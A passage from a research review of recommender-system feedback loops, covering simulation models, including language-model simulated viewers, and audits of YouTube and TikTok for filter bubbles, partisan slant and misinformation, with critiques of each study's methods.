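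Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, measured both. They started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening, then simulated two more years of choices, retraining the recommender every month. They could set how often simulated users followed a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves, from never to always. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when a person consumes every item in their history equally often and rises as a few items dominate.

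Each person's consumption became less varied over the two years at every setting, even when users ignored the recommendations completely. The recommender can't have caused the decline in that case, so a fall in variety alone doesn't support the filter bubble claim. Variety probably fell there because, when users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from their own favourites and another 40% from whatever was popular with everyone, which builds repetition into the model.

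The Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often had more varied listening than those who followed them less. Individuals' listening became less even over time, but on the counterfactual test, the recommender made it more even than it would otherwise have been. Some of that gain came from people spreading their plays across artists they already listened to rather than discovering new ones. On Amazon, the effect on individuals was small, but purchases across all users became more concentrated. With one of the eight recommenders, the Gini coefficient for the whole store rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did.

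### Clicks that misreport what people want

Recommenders usually treat a click as a sign that the person wants more of the same. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it, without knowing whether the guest loves chips or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

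In their model, each viewer has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each video, the reflective side wants another with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the viewer would like to leave, but with probability *p* the latest video appeals to the impulsive side and the viewer watches one more. Each video the reflective side wants is worth *v* on average, and *W* is the value of whatever else the viewer could be doing. The expected number of videos in a session, *T*, and the viewer's net benefit, *S*, are

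T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Let *v* = 2 and *W* = 1. With *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0, the viewer watches five videos on average, for a benefit of 5. The platform can double the average session to ten videos in two ways. If it finds videos that hold the viewer's considered interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.9, the benefit doubles to 10. If it finds videos that are harder to stop watching, raising *p* to 5/6, the benefit falls to zero. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these cases apart.

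If *p* rises any further, the benefit becomes negative and the viewer stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only *p*, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the viewer with no net benefit. They assume the platform wants to make its users happy, so the problem comes from how it interprets their behaviour rather than from greed.

This model doesn't cover the range of topics in a feed, but it changes how to interpret the two-topic example. If topic A gets its extra clicks because the viewer finds it hard to resist, the feed fills with something the viewer would prefer to see less of. A search may be better evidence than a click of what someone wants on reflection, because they have to think of a query and type it. That is only a guess, since the model doesn't include searches.

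### The amplification paradox

Automated accounts that follow YouTube's recommendations have reached increasingly partisan videos, but records of real people's viewing suggest that most viewing of extreme videos does not start with a recommendation. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) presents a simple model in which both findings are true.

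The model has 600 users and 600 videos in five political categories, from far left to far right. Far-left and far-right videos appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender finds the ten users whose histories are most like yours and offers you 20 videos that they tended to watch.

When simulated users chose among those 20 at random, as a simple bot might, the recommender offered them more and more far-left and far-right videos wherever they started. For users who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. Far-right videos made up 12.5% of the catalogue, so even with random choices, their share of recommendations was only modestly higher than their share of the catalogue.

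The result reversed when users chose according to their tastes. On average, they watched fewer far-left and far-right videos than if they had picked from the whole catalogue by taste alone. Most users had little interest in those videos and skipped them, so the recommender became less likely to offer more. The effect depends on how few people like a video, not on its politics, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it could also occur with videos about Japanese carpentry.

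The model supports Stray and colleagues' warning about bots that click at random. It is much weaker evidence that rabbit holes don't exist, because viewers' tastes never change in the model. The result might not hold if each far-right video made a viewer like the next one a little more, as in Jiang and colleagues' model. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the model with only one set of parameters, and they compare it to an existence proof, meaning that it gives a possible explanation of the conflicting findings, but not necessarily the right one.

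One response is to make the bots choose more like people. *PersonaAct* (2026) ran agents with modelled personalities on real short-video apps. On new accounts at the Chinese site Bilibili, the variety of recommended content fell by 20% for one persona and 40% for another after 800 interactions. Any personalised feed will probably narrow somewhat once the platform has data on a new user, but the gap between the two personas suggests that an audit's result can depend heavily on how its bots behave.

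### Language models as simulated viewers

Most of the models above represent a viewer with a few numbers. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to simulate viewers. Each simulated viewer has a written profile and a memory of what it has seen, and chooses among recommended items based on their descriptions.

In *SimTok*, Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues (2025) put 20 such agents on a simulated short-video app. In one version, each agent had a reason for using the app, such as entertainment or looking for information. The variety of what the agents watched dropped sharply and then partly recovered. Their satisfaction rose and fell with variety, which fits the idea that people get bored. In the other version, the agents had personality scores instead, and variety dropped and stayed low.

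A change in the agents' descriptions could determine whether the feed recovered, which is worrying. Sukiennik and colleagues also count an agent as being in a filter bubble if it has seen fewer categories than the median agent. By that rule, at most half the agents can be in a bubble, even if all of them see only one or two categories.

The largest of these simulations is relevant to YouTube's move to semantic IDs, the short codes that its newer recommender generates one after another. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* simulated 5,000 agents choosing Amazon office products and 20,000 choosing toys, and retrained the recommenders after each of 15 rounds. Recommenders that generate codes still narrowed what each agent saw, but generally less than older designs did. Codes based on which items people tend to choose together caused more narrowing than codes based on an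 item's content. YouTube's PLUM uses both kinds of information, so this comparison doesn't show whether its recommendations would narrow more or less. The agents also had to choose one product from every list, whereas a bored viewer can close the app.

### Models in which people also search

Few models include searching, although it is one of the main ways something new can enter the loop. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) models people who search, one after another, for the answer to the same factual question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. Each person clicks on one site, and the click moves that site up the ranking for those who come later. The feedback therefore passes from one person to the next, not through anyone's own search history.

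In the model, sites with an unusual claim can benefit from being rare. Suppose 20 people in every 100 want to read that vaccines are dangerous. If ten sites say so, each gets about two clicks, but if only one does, it gets all 20 and moves up the ranking, where people with no strong view are more likely to click on it. Personalised rankings can also send fairly similar people to different sites and drive their beliefs apart. But each person searches only once, so the model can't show what happens when someone's own searches build up over the years.

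*User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates something closer to a video platform. Its 50 agents could search for films, browse recommendations, chat and post messages. After each round, the recommender trained on what agents had found by searching as well as on what it had recommended. The researchers report that the agents' information narrowed, and they tested two remedies: giving agents friends with different interests, and replacing some recommendations with random ones. They didn't compare agents who searched with agents who couldn't, so the simulation doesn't show whether searching reduced or increased the narrowing.

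In *MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent simulator, agents also get posts through both recommendations and search. They search when what they have seen isn't enough to decide how to respond. The search tool ranks posts only by how closely they match the query, so an agent's past searches don't affect its later results. The researchers built the simulator to predict how news spreads and didn't measure whether agents' feeds narrowed.

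The two-topic calculation suggests that a better model would need to test where searches come from. Searches prompted by a conversation or a school project can bring back topics that the feed has dropped. But if people mostly tap suggested searches like Kuaishou's, their searches may speed up the narrowing.

### What simulation can establish about a real platform

A simulation can disprove the claim that a feedback loop must narrow a feed, since boredom, searching or exploration is enough to stop the narrowing in the simplest case. It can't show how narrow YouTube's feed becomes, because that depends on numbers outsiders don't have. In the two-topic feed, devoting 20% of slots to exploration holds A at 66%, while devoting 5% lets it reach 87%. Researchers have to measure such figures on the platform itself, as auditors have tried to do for TikTok.

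A simulator can also match real data in one respect and fail in another. MIDSim predicted the total spread of a news story on three platforms with an average error of less than 5%. But under one post, its simulated comments were mostly supportive or neutral and lacked some of the opposing views found in the real comments. That flaw might be tolerable in a model of news-sharing, but it would be much more serious in a model of political polarisation, where the people who disagree matter most.

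Most models of the feedback loop also leave out the people who make the videos. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2025) compared American viewing records from August 2021 to August 2022 with what the channels were publishing. Changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched. But among the 52 people whose views had become more extreme, production and consumption of angry content influenced each other. If creators make angrier videos because their audience watches them, the catalogue changes, and exploration within it may not recover the kinds of videos that have disappeared.

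## Audits that test the effect of searching

Audits have mostly found that people who type the same words into YouTube get similar results, whatever their history. Feeds sometimes show many more videos about a subject to accounts that have searched for it and then watched videos about it. But auditors have nearly always had their accounts do both, so nobody knows how much the searches contribute.

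### Whether people get the same search results

*Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (Hussein, Juneja and Mitra, 2020) describes a mid-2019 audit that tested whether a person's age, gender, location or watch history affects how much misinformation YouTube shows them. A shorter account of the audit, *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content* (Juneja and Mitra, 2020), lists five subjects: vaccines, the flat earth, the moon landing, the 9/11 attacks and "chemtrails" (the belief that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals). The researchers chose 49 queries on these subjects, including "moon hoax" and "is the earth flat".

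The researchers created eight new Google accounts, one for each combination of two genders and four age groups. Each account ran all 49 queries from the same place in California, and the researchers saved the top 20 results. Other bots searched from US states where interest in a given conspiracy theory was unusually high or low. Gender, age and location made no detectable difference to the amount of misinformation in the results.

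The researchers then gave other new accounts a watch history. Each account watched 20 popular videos that all promoted a conspiracy theory, all debunked it, or all took no side, and then ran the searches. Watch history affected the results for only one of the five subjects. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos got more anti-vaccine videos when they searched about vaccines.

Even that result could easily be chance. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if history had no effect, was 0.043. Five independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. The test also treated about 6,500 search results as separate observations, although many came from similar accounts running the same query. This tends to make chance differences look more significant than they are.

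Counting misinformation can also miss personalisation, because two accounts could get completely different videos and still have the same score. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, compared the lists of videos directly. About two years after the 2020 US presidential election, they recruited 99 American YouTube users, who installed a browser extension for nine days. Each day, the extension ran 88 searches about the election, such as "rigged election" and "mail in ballots 2020", both in a window signed in to the person's own account and in an incognito window, where YouTube doesn't personalise.

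The search results in the two windows were nearly the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents, although 34% of participants believed that YouTube personalises search results to a great extent. The "up next" suggestions differed a lot between the windows but contained about the same amount of misinformation, so an audit that counted only misinformation would have missed the difference.

These accounts had real people's histories, which makes the finding more convincing than one from bots that have watched 20 videos. But elections may be a special case. YouTube had introduced policies against election misinformation, and the results for 84 of the 88 queries leaned towards videos that opposed it. YouTube could show different users similar results on such a sensitive subject and still personalise a search for "python" according to whether someone watches programming lessons or videos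 about snakes. Both windows ran on the same computer, so the comparison doesn't measure any effect of location.

The researchers in both audits tried to control the effect of past searches, not measure it. Hussein and colleagues' bots waited 20 minutes after every query to keep it from affecting the next. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra's extension ran the queries in the same order for everyone, so that any carry-over would be the same for all participants. The researchers evidently thought carry-over was possible, but their precautions don't show how large it is or whether a 20-minute wait prevents it.

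The browser extension's data suggest that, at least for the election, even a lot of past searching doesn't change later search results much. The extension repeated its searches daily and deleted the history it had created only at the start of the fourth and seventh days. By the third day, each signed-in account had already made 176 searches about the election and played election videos, yet its search results still closely matched those in the incognito window.

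The wording of a query can strongly affect the results even without a search history. In their Kyrgyzstan audit, Escher and colleagues took 144 popular search terms, 59 reflecting children's interests and 85 reflecting adults'. They searched for each term three ways (as originally typed, in Russian, and in Kyrgyz), using a fresh browser for each of the 432 searches. Words that exist in only one of the two languages returned mostly videos in that language. But for 52 terms spelled the same in both, such as "Minecraft" and "Harry Potter", the odds of getting a Russian video were nearly five times the odds of getting a Kyrgyz one.

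Children's searches also returned more Russian videos than adults' searches, even when the researchers used equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz terms. A Kyrgyz-speaking child who looks up Minecraft will therefore probably click on a Russian video, which then enters the child's watch history. So search results that are the same for everyone can still influence a personalised feed. Escher and colleagues suggest that parents translate a child's request into Kyrgyz before typing it. Each browser made only one search, so the researchers couldn't test whether a child who always searches in Kyrgyz would eventually get Minecraft videos in Kyrgyz.

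### TikTok feeds after a day of searching

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues tested what happens to a feed after an account searches for a subject and watches videos about it. They ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026, all set up to look as if they belonged to Americans aged 18 to 24. They assigned most accounts an interest in one polarising topic (the flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics) and one side of it.

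Each account spent its first day acquiring this interest, which auditors call seeding. An anti-vaccine account, for example, searched for phrases like "why vaccines are dangerous". GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, read the descriptions and transcripts of the first 51 results and picked out the videos that matched the account's topic and side. The account watched each of these to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. If necessary, it ran more searches until it reached 25 videos.

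After a day's pause, the account browsed the For You page for up to about an hour a day over 15 days. It watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched its interest and every cooking video, which served as a neutral comparison. It skipped everything else after a second or two. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the language model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90% of the time.

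Half of the September accounts, eight for each topic, had searched only for their polarising topic. The table shows what TikTok recommended to them. The paper's main text and appendix give different totals for videos on the topic, without explaining why. The figures for cooking and unrelated videos come from the appendix.

| Topic searched for | On the topic (main text) | On the topic (appendix) | Cooking | Unrelated |
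|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 3,010 | 714 | 3,953 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 472 | 2,675 | 6,822 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 121 | 510 | 9,372 |
| Climate change | 6 | 3 | 1,202 | 3,894 |

The topics rank in the same order on both counts, and the differences between them are very large. By the main text's count, each politics account got about 43 political videos a day. The eight climate accounts got six climate videos in total over 15 days.

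Cooking videos eventually dominated most of the other feeds. They outnumbered flat-earth videos after about five days, but only towards the end did they make up more than half of the videos in the vaccine accounts' feeds. The accounts contributed to this by liking every cooking video they encountered. The audit therefore shows what happens to someone who is interested in vaccines and also likes cooking videos. Someone who skipped the cooking videos might get a different feed.

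Politics and cooking together soon made up 60–80% of the politics accounts' feeds. Cooking reached about a quarter but stayed below politics. Towards the end of the third and sixth days, the share of videos matching the accounts' interests fell to about 20%, roughly its starting level, and then recovered. Pecher and colleagues interpret these dips as exploration. The platform in the two-topic model reserved the same share of slots for exploration in every round, whereas TikTok seems to do some of its exploring in bursts.

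Popularity alone doesn't explain why TikTok treated the topics so differently. TikTok's own count for the most common vaccine hashtags totalled about 22 million, compared with 31 million for US politics and 0.6 million for the flat earth. Yet the flat-earth accounts got several times as many videos on their topic as the vaccine accounts did. TikTok may deliberately hold back some subjects. While choosing search phrases, the researchers found that it blocked results for some, often ones about climate change. But an outside audit can't establish why a video didn't appear.

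The best evidence that the first day mattered comes from the other 32 September accounts. They had the same polarising interests and followed the same rules on the For You page, but they began by searching for cooking and watching 25 cooking videos, then did the same for their polarising topic. Videos matching their interests quickly rose to about 70% of the feed, and nearly all of these videos were about cooking, even for the accounts interested in politics. After three days, the researchers had the accounts search for their polarising topic again and watch another 25 videos on it, but the feeds hardly changed.

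With 25 extra cooking videos at the start, the politics accounts got two weeks of mostly recipes instead of mostly politics. This looks like the feedback loop from the mathematical models.

### Which side the feed took

Accounts that had searched for one side of US politics mostly got recommendations for videos from that side. Right-leaning accounts searched for phrases like "Donald Trump achievements", and left-leaning accounts searched for phrases like "Donald Trump controversies". Both groups got similar numbers of videos from their own side and only occasional ones from the other. The balance between the sides didn't change over the 15 days. The researchers recorded which side each video took but not how extreme it was, so these results can't show whether the recommended videos became more extreme over time.

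The results for conspiracy theories were more lopsided. Accounts that had searched for flat-earth claims got mostly videos supporting those claims. Accounts that had searched for videos debunking the flat earth got only about eight videos on the subject, on average, in 15 days. The first group even got more debunking videos (53) than the second. Accounts with an anti-vaccine interest got about two vaccine videos each, too few to form a bubble.

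In January 2026, the researchers ran four more accounts that had searched for and watched 25 videos from each side of US politics. For nine days, these accounts responded the same way to political videos from both sides, but TikTok recommended far more left-leaning ones. On a scale from 1 (all right-leaning) to −1 (all left-leaning), their feeds began at about −0.7 and ended at about −0.8. If the scale is linear, left-leaning videos rose from about 85% to about 90% of the political videos.

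Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may explain this. That seems plausible, because an account that likes everything political doesn't correct an imbalance in what is popular that week. Four accounts over nine days can't show whether TikTok leans left in general. All 68 accounts were also new, and TikTok may show new users a wider range of videos than it shows people whose viewing habits it has already recorded.

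### News browsing outside YouTube

YouTube can also learn about people from what they do elsewhere. Many news sites carry Google trackers, which can record visits even if the visitor never opens YouTube. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) tested whether reading the news changes the YouTube homepage.

The researchers ran 100 automated browsers, none logged in to a Google account. Because YouTube's homepage stayed empty until a browser had watched something, each one first played a sports video. Most then visited 20 news articles a day for five days, while a control group visited none. Depending on the group, the articles came from far-left, left, right or far-right outlets, or had been labelled as misinformation by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They ran the experiment in Chrome, which allowed tracking, and in Brave, which blocks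 it.

To measure misinformation, they compared the embedding of each recommended video's title and transcript with the embeddings of false claims that PolitiFact had collected. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The recommendations' similarity to the false claims rose by 0.0134 in Chrome but didn't rise in Brave.

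The contrast between the browsers suggests that tracking had some effect, but 0.0134 is a very small change, and these are preliminary results reported without a margin of error. A video can also score higher without containing misinformation. A report debunking a false claim about vaccines uses many of the same words as the claim, and almost any political news will resemble PolitiFact's collection more than a football match does, so the browsers with higher scores may simply have received more news.

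The effect could be different for people who are logged in to Google, and Chouaki and colleagues plan to test this next. The browsers in their audit also made no searches, so it can't show whether Google searches affect YouTube's recommendations, as YouTube says they do.

### Separating the query from the video

Pecher and colleagues' accounts searched for a subject, then watched, liked and bookmarked videos about it. Any of these four actions could have caused any changes in the feed, so the audit can't show what happens when someone searches for "flat earth proof" out of curiosity and then closes the app.

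Many other audits have the same problem. *AutoLike* (2025), which describes software that learns to steer a feed through actions such as liking and watching, notes that earlier studies often searched for and watched chosen videos before opening the feed. In *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), a YouTube audit about abortion, each bot first watched videos from the results of set queries. Researchers can avoid the problem by building a history only by watching videos, as Escher and colleagues did for their tests of recommendations, but then they can't measure the effect of searching.

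Searches can also affect the results of an audit that is mainly about watching. In March 2021, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues repeated part of Hussein and colleagues' work for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021). Their bots watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and ran five queries after every second video to see whether the search results had changed. The researchers found that misinformation bubbles formed in some situations but not others. But by the end of this phase, each bot had made 100 searches on the subject, for phrases such as "9/11 conspiracy", so any change in its recommendations could have come partly from searches that the researchers had intended only as measurements.

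When the feed hardly responds, it matters much less that the accounts did more than search. TikTok recommended almost no climate videos to accounts that had searched for them, watched 25, and liked and bookmarked all 25. Unless something else cancelled out their effect, the searches can't have added many climate videos to the feed. The response was large for US politics, and the searches could account for most of it or almost none.

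*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) comes closest to providing evidence about the effect of the search query itself. Yan and Wu needed accounts that TikTok would treat as left-wing or right-wing, so that they could compare the comments each side saw. In a pilot, they had accounts watch many partisan election videos, but this didn't personalise the feeds enough. They then switched to "search-then-watch". In April 2025, each account searched for a partisan channel such as Fox News, opened its page and watched ten videos, then did the same with four more channels. It repeated this for three days.

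This worked for 17 of the 20 accounts, although four of the 17 needed an extra day or two. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the successful left-leaning accounts were left-leaning and 5% were right-leaning. For the successful right-leaning accounts, 41% were right-leaning and 6% left-leaning. Yan and Wu think searching made the difference, because typing "foxnews" shows what a person wants more clearly than watching a video does.

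They may be right, but the two methods also differed in what the accounts watched. The pilot accounts watched randomly chosen videos, while the later accounts opened the pages of five prominent channels and watched ten videos in a row from each. TikTok could have learned the later accounts' politics from this viewing even if the accounts had reached the same pages through a link. Yan and Wu also had no accounts that searched without watching.

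An audit can find that an action has no effect because the platform never registered it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and then examined the data that TikTok held on the accounts it used. It found that the recommender may ignore explicit actions in some audits, and that following an account didn't seem to work on TikTok's website even for real users. Small changes to the simulated behaviour, such as a slightly different topic or frequency of actions, could also affect the results.

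### An experiment that would settle it

None of these audits recorded the feed of an account that had searched but played no videos. Hussein and colleagues unintentionally came close when their eight new accounts ran 49 conspiracy-related searches before watching anything, but the researchers saved only the search results.

The browser extension used by Juneja and colleagues may have recorded enough to give a rough estimate of how searches affect the homepage. Each day, it saved the person's homepage, played election videos, saved the homepage again and then ran its 88 searches. Comparing the second homepage with the first one saved the next day would give some idea of the searches' effect, though anything the person watched in between would make the result less clear. Juneja and colleagues compared the homepages from before and after the videos, but not those from before and after the searches.

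A proper test needs four groups of otherwise identical accounts. One group searches for knee exercises and plays nothing. Another watches ten knee videos by opening their web addresses directly. A third makes the same searches and watches the same ten videos for the same length of time, and the last does neither. These invented figures show what share of each group's recommendations might then be about knees:

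| | Watched nothing | Watched ten knee videos |
|---|---|---|
| No searches | 2% | 12% |
| Searched for knee exercises | 3% | 15% |

In this example, searching adds one percentage point on its own and three points for accounts that also watch. Watching adds ten points without any searching. An audit that compared only the accounts that did both with the accounts that did neither would find a difference of 13 points, but could not determine how much of it came from searching.

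On YouTube, every account would first have to watch the same unrelated video, as Chouaki and colleagues' browsers did, because otherwise there would be no homepage recommendations to record. TikTok is harder to test because opening the feed starts a video, which adds to the watch history. Yan and Wu avoided this by using software that requested a list of recommended videos from TikTok's servers and ended the session before any of them played. On both platforms, the researchers would need to record the recommendations after an hour, a day and a week to find out how long a search affects them. They would also have to repeat the test with several topics, because TikTok treated politics and climate change so differently.

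The main obstacle is the size of the experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 0.05 threshold, researchers would need about 3,800 recommendations per group. Yan and Wu's method collected about 60 per account, so the experiment would require roughly 64 accounts per group, or about 255 in total. The actual number would be higher because recommendations to the same account tend to resemble each other. Pecher and colleagues ran 68 accounts in total and compared groups of eight for each topic.

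## Audits of accounts with political or misinformation viewing histories

Auditors agree that YouTube mostly recommends conservative videos to accounts that watch only conservative videos, and liberal videos to accounts that watch only liberal ones. They disagree about whether the recommendations then become more extreme, and about whether platforms favour the left or the right. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they set up their accounts and labelled the videos.

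### A dispute about accounts with no history

Two early studies of whether YouTube leads viewers towards extreme content reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked who commented on channels in three communities known as the Intellectual Dark Web, the alt-lite and the alt-right. They found that many commenters moved over time from the milder channels to the more extreme ones. In *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), Ledwich and Zaitsev categorised more than 800 political channels and examined which ones YouTube recommended. They argued that YouTube's recommendations favoured mainstream media over independent channels and so, if anything, deradicalised people.

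These findings conflict less than they seem to. The comments show that people moved, but the cause could have been a search, a link on another site or a friend's advice. Both teams also collected recommendations without a viewing history, and someone who has watched alt-lite channels for a year would probably see different ones. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Ng, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, 2023) points out that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this problem.

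Ng and colleagues tested how much a user's history affects recommendations. Between December 2021 and August 2022, they asked 113 people to start from a World Health Organization video about vaccine side effects and reach an anti-vaccine video in as few clicks as possible. They also ran 40 trails in browsers with no history, always following the top recommendation. The participants' recommendations became slightly more pro-vaccine along the way, while those in the browsers with no history drifted towards unrelated videos. Anti-vaccine videos made up less than 6% of the participants' recommendations at every step, even though the participants were looking for them.

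The researchers conclude that a clean browser gives an inaccurate picture of what real users see. They are probably right, but the people picked their own videos while the browsers followed a rule, so some of the difference in drift may come from the choice of videos.

### YouTube's homepage and "up next" list

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, gave their accounts a history first. To label a video, they found the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those users followed. The video's slant is

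slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people who shared a video follow 30 left-wing figures and 10 right-wing ones between them, the video's slant is (10 − 30)/40 = −0.5. The researchers called videos below −0.6 very left and those at +0.6 or above very right, and divided the rest into left, centre and right.

The researchers trained 100,000 bots by having each one watch 100 videos from one of the five categories, for 30 seconds per video. They then recorded each bot's homepage and had the bot follow the "up next" suggestions for 20 videos. They deposited the data in July 2022, so the results describe YouTube before then. The table shows the homepage recommendations for the two most partisan groups of bots.

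| Homepage recommendations | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Top video, same category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| Top video, same side | 77.0% | 81.7% |
| Top video, opposite side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| First eight videos, same side | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| First eight videos, opposite side | 23.0% | 14.3% |

These homepages lean toward the account's own side but still include videos from the other. Nearly a quarter of the first eight recommendations to very-left accounts came from the right.

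YouTube's recommendations also seemed to follow the political leaning of the videos an account had watched, not just the channel they came from. In a smaller test, the researchers trained more than 30 bots only on MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel, and as many only on Fox News. The top recommendation almost always matched the channel's politics, but only 23 of the MSNBC bots' 184 homepage recommendations came from MSNBC itself. Other bots watched a balanced mix of 40% very-left, 20% centre and 40% very-right videos, and their homepages leaned heavily to the right.

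Following the "up next" list had less effect. For very-right accounts, very-right videos were 1.7 times as common after one step as at the start, but only about 1.4 times as common after 20 steps. Their share seems to have jumped and then partly fallen back, rather than risen steadily. For very-left accounts, the share of very-left videos stayed roughly level.

Haroon and colleagues measured extremity in two ways, one of which was average slant. Over 20 steps, the average moved only slightly, from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts. They detected no such movement for the other three groups.

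However, this measure would have had trouble detecting a large change, because the researchers averaged only the videos in each bot's own category. The very-right average had to lie between +0.6 and +1, and if a "right" bot moved on to very-right videos, those videos wouldn't count towards its average. Slant also reflects who shares a video, not what is in it, so a mild campaign speech that only Republicans share could score +0.95.

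Their other measure used lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels from earlier research. The lists include QAnon, conspiracy and white-identitarian channels, but also channels categorized as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so a channel didn't have to promote violence or falsehoods to be listed. The listed channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, after which their share fell.

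Yet 36% of the bots came across at least one of these channels. Both figures can be true because small chances add up. If each suggestion had a 2% chance of coming from a listed channel, someone who saw 20 independent suggestions would have a 33% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). The proportion was highest among very-right bots (40%), but it was still 32% among centre bots, so most of this exposure didn't depend on having an extreme history.

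### How quickly an account can change sides

*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when an account's viewing changes. The researchers created 360 accounts and ran them in YouTube's Android app between 13 December 2022 and 3 January 2023. The accounts were split equally among six political groups: Far Left, Left, Center, Anti-Woke, Right and Far Right. These labels came from earlier researchers' classifications of channels, including Ledwich and Zaitsev's.

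Before the accounts had watched anything, only 3% of their homepage recommendations were news or politics. Of those political videos, 51% were Center, 42% Left and 6% Right, with almost none from the other groups.

Each account then watched 30 videos from its own group, and the researchers saved the top 20 homepage recommendations after every video. YouTube's recommendations adapted quickly. After a single video, 78% of the labelled recommendations to Left accounts were Left, and 50% of those to Far Right accounts were Far Right. These figures exclude homepages where fewer than half the videos had a political label. Recommendations may adapt unusually fast for an account with no other history, because YouTube has only that one video to go on.

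Next, the accounts watched 30 videos from a different group. The researchers counted how many it took for the new group to overtake the old one on the homepage and stay ahead. Accounts going from Far Right to Far Left needed two videos on average, while those going the other way needed 29. One video was enough to go from Right to Left, but 30 weren't enough to go from Left to Right.

In the last stage, the accounts watched whatever video was at the top of the homepage, and did this 30 times. Most drifted towards Center, and the Far Left and Far Right groups kept the fewest accounts.

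Popularity could explain part of the asymmetry. The Left group included late-night talk shows and had the most views of any group, so a recommender that favors popular videos would be more likely to suggest them. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for the number of videos in each group, which does not account for views. But popularity can't explain the gap between the extremes, because the Far Right group had more videos and more views than the Far Left group. The researchers repeated the test on those two groups six months later and again found a stronger pull away from the Far Right than from the Far Left.

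YouTube may have been deliberately demoting some far-right channels. The researchers considered one possible reason, that right-wing videos contain more misinformation, but rejected it after comparing titles and transcripts with 17,689 headlines that fact-checkers had rejected. At their stricter threshold, only 0.0005% of videos matched. That rate is so low that the test probably missed most of the misinformation, and YouTube could also demote a channel for reasons other than false claims.

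### Building a misinformation bubble and undoing it

Tomlein and colleagues tested whether an account could get out of a misinformation bubble by watching videos that debunk the misinformation. In their March 2021 audit, ten bots for each conspiracy theory watched 40 videos promoting it and then 40 debunking it, for up to half an hour each. The researchers scored each recommendation 1 if it promoted the theory, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise. These are the average scores for the top ten recommendations shown beside the video that was playing:

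| Subject | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

A misinformation bubble clearly formed for only two of the five subjects. The share of recommendations promoting 9/11 conspiracies rose from 14% to 43%, and the share promoting anti-vaccine claims rose from 2% to 13%. The smaller rises for chemtrails and the flat earth could be due to chance, and so could the shift towards debunking in recommendations about the moon landing. The search results didn't get worse for any subject.

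After the debunking videos, the 9/11 share fell back to 13% and the anti-vaccine share to zero. For chemtrails, the flat earth and vaccines, the recommendations ended up better than at the start.

This recovery is less impressive than it looks. The researchers took the first two readings while the bots played conspiracy videos and the last while they played debunking videos. Because "up next" depends mainly on the current video, the last reading would probably have improved even if YouTube had not used the bot's earlier viewing history. The homepage would have been a better test. The bots saved their homepages, but the researchers didn't label the videos on them because there were too many and they were too varied.

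The first two readings don't have this problem because the bots were playing a conspiracy video each time. The 9/11 result is therefore good evidence that an account's history can worsen its recommendations, although that history included the bots' repeated searches.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

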